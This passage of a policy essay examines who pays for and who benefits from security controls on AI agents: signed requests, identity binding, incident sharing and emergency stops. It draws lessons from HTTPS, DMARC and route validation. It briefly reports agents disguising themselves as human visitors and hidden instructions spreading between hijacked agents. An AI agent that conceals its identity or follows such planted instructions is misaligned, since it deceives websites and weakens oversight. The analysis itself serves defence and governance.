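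JPMorgan's talks about Chase cards will help show why the bank blocked agents. If it publishes its security requirements and later gives access to a small provider that meets them, it was probably blocking agents for the reasons it gave. If only a few large technology companies gain access, the block will have served mainly to get them to negotiate, even if the tokens they receive are safe.

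## Controls that mainly protect people outside the contract

An agent provider that identifies its agents mostly helps the websites they visit, and it risks having the agents blocked. With some other controls too, the company that pays for them gets little of the benefit, so one would expect companies to underinvest in them. Three older internet security measures show how far that expectation holds.

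### Four controls and who pays for them

An agent provider can identify its agents by adding a digital signature to each request they send, which lets websites limit, charge or block them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent disguised as an ordinary browser gets into 90% of online shops, while a signed one gets into 75% because some shops block every agent they recognise. The provider then loses a sixth of its successful visits by signing. If shops get better at detection and a disguised agent gets into only 60%, signing gives the provider a quarter more successful visits. Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for agents, argues that agents will identify themselves only if websites don't indiscriminately punish those that do.

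A signature identifies a service, but the victim of a fraud needs to find a responsible person or company. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for linking the service to that person or company, and compare it to a car's licence plate. The identity needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it for a legal claim. Most of the benefit goes to the victim, and the user gives up some privacy. A platform has its own reason to demand identity when it is the victim, as Spotify was when one person fraudulently obtained more than $10 million in royalties from it by automating the creation and streaming of music.

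Incident sharing means telling other companies about an attack or a failure. The reporting company risks bad publicity and lawsuits, while its competitors get the warning. An emergency stop would suspend many agents at once, for instance while a hidden instruction spreads from one agent to the next. Every participating vendor would lose revenue during the stop, and the people who would gain most are those the attack hasn't reached.

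| Control | Who bears most of the cost | Who gets most of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | Agent provider | Websites |
| Link to a responsible person | Agent provider and user | Victims of fraud or mistakes |
| Incident sharing | Company that reports | Other companies and their customers |
| Emergency stop | Vendors and users whose work stops | People the attack hasn't reached |

### Encrypted web connections

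HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website so that somebody on the same network can't read or change it. The website needs a certificate proving that it controls its address. For years, website owners had to buy, install and remember to renew these certificates, while visitors got much of the protection.

HTTPS dates from the mid-1990s, but fewer than 40% of page loads in Firefox used it in December 2015, when the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to everyone. The share reached 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020.

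Let's Encrypt made website encryption certificates free and automated most of the work of setting them up. In early 2020 it served about 192 million websites on a yearly budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site. Donors and corporate sponsors paid for it. Cloudflare had already made encryption free for its own customers in 2014, so at least one infrastructure vendor thought giving it away was good business.

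Browser makers also put pressure on sites without encryption. In January 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn people about unencrypted pages that asked for a password, and in July 2018 Chrome began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure". Site owners who had ignored the risk to visitors could now lose visitors because of the warnings.

These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But most page loads already used HTTPS a year before Chrome's broadest warning, which suggests that free certificates and the narrower warnings caused much of the shift. Google could apply this pressure with little effort or expense, because it controlled the most popular browser and website owners had to carry out and pay for the switch.

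### Email sender authentication

Email's original design lets anyone put a bank's address in the "from" line. Two later standards let the bank sign its messages and list the servers that may send its mail. A third, DMARC, released in 2012, lets the bank tell email services whether to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail these checks. The bank does the work, and the people who would have received forged messages get most of the protection.

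In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to use all three standards from February 2024. Google applied the rule to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. Senders that ignored it risked having their mail rejected or sent to spam, a serious problem for a company that sells by email. Google later reported a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. EasyDMARC, which sells tools for setting up these standards, found that about 27% of 1.8 million leading domains had a DMARC record in 2023, and 48% did in 2025. Microsoft introduced a similar rule for its consumer email service in May 2025.

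Many senders did only the minimum. Google and Yahoo accept a DMARC record that asks email services to take no action against forged messages, and EasyDMARC found that fewer than 8% of the domains asked services to reject them. Spammers can also authenticate mail from addresses they own. The figures are therefore good evidence that a large email service can get senders to adopt a standard, but weaker evidence that fraud fell.

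### Internet route validation

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks that announce to each other which addresses they can reach. Networks traditionally accepted these announcements without checking them, so one network could divert another's traffic by mistake or on purpose. In April 2018 thieves diverted traffic meant for Amazon's address-lookup service and stole about $150,000 in cryptocurrency from users of a website that relied on it.

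In route validation, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that contradict the record. Neither step does much without the other. A network that rejects false routes protects its own customers and also people on other networks further along, but a mistaken record could make it cut off legitimate traffic.

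The regional registries that hand out internet addresses began offering signed records in 2011. Adoption was slow until large carriers started rejecting bad routes. AT&T was the first, in 2019, and several other international carriers followed over the next two years. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, reported that about a third of routes had a signed record in 2022. For the older and more common type of address, the share passed half in May 2024. Kentik also estimated that checking routes against these records reduced the spread of a false route by half to two-thirds.

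US regulators proposed in 2024 that the largest broadband companies report on their route security, but by then adoption had passed 50%. This is a success for voluntary action, although it took 13 years and false routes still spread through networks that don't check them.

### Where one firm could force the change

| Measure | First available | Adoption | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | Mid-1990s | Under 40% of Firefox page loads in 2015, 81% in 2020 | A few browser makers |
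| DMARC | 2012 | 27% of leading domains in 2023, 48% in 2025 | A few email services |
| Route validation | 2011 | About a third of routes in 2022, half in 2024 | No single firm |

Companies underinvested in all three measures for a long time. Browser makers and email services then changed other companies' incentives because they controlled the visitors and mail delivery those companies needed. No carrier had that much power over routing. The largest carriers had to act one after another, and each risked cutting off its own customers before it could count on the others to act.

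These powerful firms also had commercial reasons to act. Less forged mail makes Gmail a better product, and Google's advertising business depends on people trusting the web. A control for agents might therefore spread quickly if a company that many agents or websites rely on would profit from requiring it.

### Signing agents' web requests

Web Bot Auth is the leading standard for identifying agents to websites. The provider keeps a private key, publishes the matching public key at a web address it controls, and signs each request. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. This is much harder to fake than the older method, in which a program sends only its name.

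*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard, says that a valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent, whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. It also says that signing is voluntary and that a provider with a bad reputation can start again under a new address. The protocol is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

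Few providers signed their agents' requests at first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that only one of 30 prominent agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, did so. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and six used browser labels and network addresses that made them look like human visitors. One would expect this if disclosure mostly benefits people other than the providers and their customers.

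Adoption has grown since then. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore signs its browser traffic and that Google signs some of its agent's requests, though Google calls the signing experimental and tells websites to keep relying mainly on older checks. Cloudflare proposed the standard in May 2025, and an IETF working group adopted it in September 2026, after more than a year of commercial use.

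Websites don't have to build the checks themselves, because the companies that carry their traffic do it. Cloudflare and Akamai both verify signatures across their networks, and Akamai lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block verified agents. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes also build on Web Bot Auth.

These companies can make money from identification because they already sell services to the websites that benefit. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) says that more than half the traffic reaching its customers' sites is automated. Cloudflare offers those customers tools to see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. Sites need identification to charge because they have to know whom to bill. Cloudflare added signatures to its list of verified bots on 1 July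 2025, the same day it began testing a system that lets sites charge AI crawlers.

Cloudflare also sells detection that makes it less attractive for agents to disguise themselves. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe a system that watches how a visitor behaves through a whole session. It made 206 million evaluations across more than 73,000 sites and other web domains in one day. To become verified, a bot or agent must declare itself honestly and not abuse the trust it has earned. Cloudflare withdraws the status from any that abuse that trust. Detection and verification together let shops catch disguised agents and admit honest ones, and in the invented example signing was profitable only when shops did both.

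Fortune (2026) also describes a service that gives any user a permanent identity to assign to their agents and a wallet the agents can spend from. Cloudflare therefore has a commercial stake in identification on both sides of a purchase.

The drawback is that Cloudflare decides which agents many websites see as trustworthy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that providers must apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare delists them if their traffic drops off. It calls this both quality control and gatekeeping, which seems fair. A small, honest provider could sign every request and still not be listed. As Browserbase points out, an agent's identity is more useful when more parties accept it, so a provider has good reason to satisfy the largest checker first.

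### Finding the person behind an agent

If a signature identifies only the agent provider, a website attacked by one user of a shared agent service may block all the service's users, including those Cloudflare calls "honest ones who just want to order pizza". The provider then loses business because of one customer, which gives it a commercial reason to help websites tell its users apart.

Cloudflare's control is a code that stands for one user of an agent, so a site can act against that user alone. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that the company introduced it in November 2026, along with a coalition that will take agent identity to standards bodies. The coalition had not named its members, so it doesn't yet count as adoption. Cloudflare's announcement, *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), presents agents as intermediaries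 that hide the user from the website. Cloudflare sells to websites and may exaggerate how much of the burden falls on them, but it is right that a site can't hold a user responsible if it sees only the user's agent.

A website can use a code like this to ban a troublesome user, but suing that user requires someone to know which person the code stands for. Websites will pay for a way to ban abusive users, but they have less reason to pay for one that helps a stranger recover money from those users. Tracing also has drawbacks for users. Chan and colleagues warn that it could discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked records of agents' activity could help attackers choose valuable targets.

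Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents came up repeatedly at the San Francisco meeting of the IETF, a standards body. Separate groups there discussed permissions, software identity, and how to trace what agents do on someone's behalf. Agreement among these groups would make it easier to match an agent's activity across several vendors' logs.

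In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, proposed a project on agent identity and authorisation and asked for comments. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in a NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*, that agents need a strong identity foundation. NIST can't force private companies to follow its guidance and doesn't earn money from it. But government buyers and auditors often use that guidance, so it could help many vendors adopt controls together, which no single firm can make them do.

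### Sharing incidents

AI companies have taken a step towards sharing information about incidents. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members pay for the forum, and sharing this information brings them no direct revenue.

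Such an agreement can work among a few large companies. Suppose ten companies each discover one new attack a year, and each attack would cost every other company $1 million unless the discoverer reported it. Reporting an attack costs the discoverer $200,000 in staff time and embarrassment. If they all report, each company spends $200,000 and avoids $9 million in losses. But each could save the $200,000 by reading the other nine reports and hiding its own discovery. Ten companies that deal with each other every year can notice and exclude a member that never reports, which would be harder for a thousand vendors.

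Members exchange these reports privately, so outsiders can't tell how often they do or whether the warnings prevent attacks. An infrastructure vendor that isn't a member, such as a bank or a small cloud host, could also receive a hijacked agent's requests without receiving the warning. Chan suggests a broader system that would combine anonymised records of agents' behaviour from many companies to look for signs of a large failure. He compares it to the council that watches for risks across the US financial system, which the government created only after the 2008 crisis. He also notes that competition could discourage companies from sharing enough.

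CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities, is a discouraging precedent. Security teams around the world use its numbers to identify flaws, and the US government funds it through a single contract. In April 2025 that contract came within a day of expiring before the government extended it. The companies that relied on the list could easily have paid for it together, but they had left the funding to the government.

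Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law is aimed at catastrophic harm, so it would not cover an agent deleting one company's database. It also doesn't apply to a vendor just because agents use its systems.

### Stopping many agents at once

A vendor can already stop agents in its own systems, as Salesforce did when it revoked Drift's tokens. An attack that spreads between vendors is harder to stop. If a hijacked agent can act through email, cloud storage and payment accounts, blocking it at one vendor leaves the others exposed.

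Chan and colleagues propose giving agents a separate way to access a service, called an agent channel. A vendor could close the channel during an attack without interrupting people's use of the service. Vendors could attract agents to it by making it faster or simpler than the website people use. But agents that can already use ordinary websites don't need a separate channel. OpenAI's Dots, for example, can sign in through a password manager, so closing an agent channel wouldn't necessarily stop them.

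No public arrangement appears to let anyone suspend a given agent at many unrelated vendors. The existing tools cover parts of the problem:

- The company that supplies the underlying AI model can cut off every agent that uses its servers, but not agents that run a downloaded model on someone else's computer.
- Cloudflare can withdraw an agent's verified status, but each website still decides what to do about it.
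- A standard that the OpenID Foundation completed in September 2025 lets one company tell another that a login may be unsafe, but the recipient chooses whether to act.

Web Bot Auth is of little help in an emergency because, according to Rijo, it has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The owner can only remove the key from its published list, and the change reaches each website when that site next updates its copy. That delay is tolerable for ordinary traffic but could be harmful during a fast attack.

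A regulator requires every US stock exchange to follow the same circuit breakers, which halted trading four times in less than two weeks in March 2020. Without that rule, an exchange that halted trading alone would lose business to those that stayed open. A cloud vendor that suspended agents on suspicion would also lose business to its competitors, and could face complaints from customers whose work it had interrupted unnecessarily.

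A central stop could also cause an outage by mistake. In November 2025 a faulty file in Cloudflare's bot-detection system took many websites offline for hours. Any shared stop for agents would need a narrow target, an automatic expiry and someone with clear authority to reverse it. These features cost money to build and test, and a vendor earns nothing from them in a year without an emergency.

### Whether platforms will do enough without a mandate

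Chan gives several reasons for optimism about private companies. Google and Microsoft stake much of their reputation on security, and other firms, including Cloudflare, make security a selling point. He also thinks companies might build some protection against systemic failures that would damage the whole industry's reputation. He thinks governments, besides watching for gaps, might help by bringing companies together to agree on standards.

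In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that voluntary identification will fall short for four reasons. People harmed by a stranger's agent never had a chance to check it first. Deceptive agents can present false credentials. Some buyers and platforms prefer anonymity, for example because they are laundering money. Others would rather not check because it costs money and they can't be blamed for what they didn't know.

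One proposal would create a public registry linking agents to their human owners. Agents that take economically significant actions would have to present credentials, and businesses would have to verify them. A shop would normally see only that the credential was valid, much as it accepts a credit card without investigating the cardholder. The full proposal is ambitious because it would put agents inside a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by people. A lighter version would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

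Browser makers and email services got millions of website owners and senders to adopt older security measures without a law, so a mandate isn't always necessary. But those senders wanted to reach Gmail users. A platform has much less power over someone willing to disguise an agent, just as authentication rules didn't stop spammers from buying their own domains.

Large platforms will probably get most honest providers to sign their requests without a mandate, because websites pay for the checks and providers want access to those websites. A mandate might do harm if it wrote an unfinished standard into law or made small providers pay for an expensive registration. Governments would do better to watch whether Cloudflare and other gatekeepers treat small providers fairly.

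The case for a mandate is stronger for tracing and incident reporting. A platform will trace users who cost it money, but it gains little from helping a stranger sue one of them. Members of a small industry group may warn each other, but they have less reason to warn every bank and cloud host. A law could require intermediaries to keep identity records for a limited time and release them only through a court. This would help victims without showing every website who its visitors are.

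Vendors have the least commercial incentive to build emergency stops, because each vendor loses money by stopping first and no single firm controls all the places where an agent can act. A modest rule could require large vendors to be able to suspend one provider's agents within an hour, and to test this once a year. Many of them already have most of the technology they would need, so the main difficulty would be agreeing on who may give the order.
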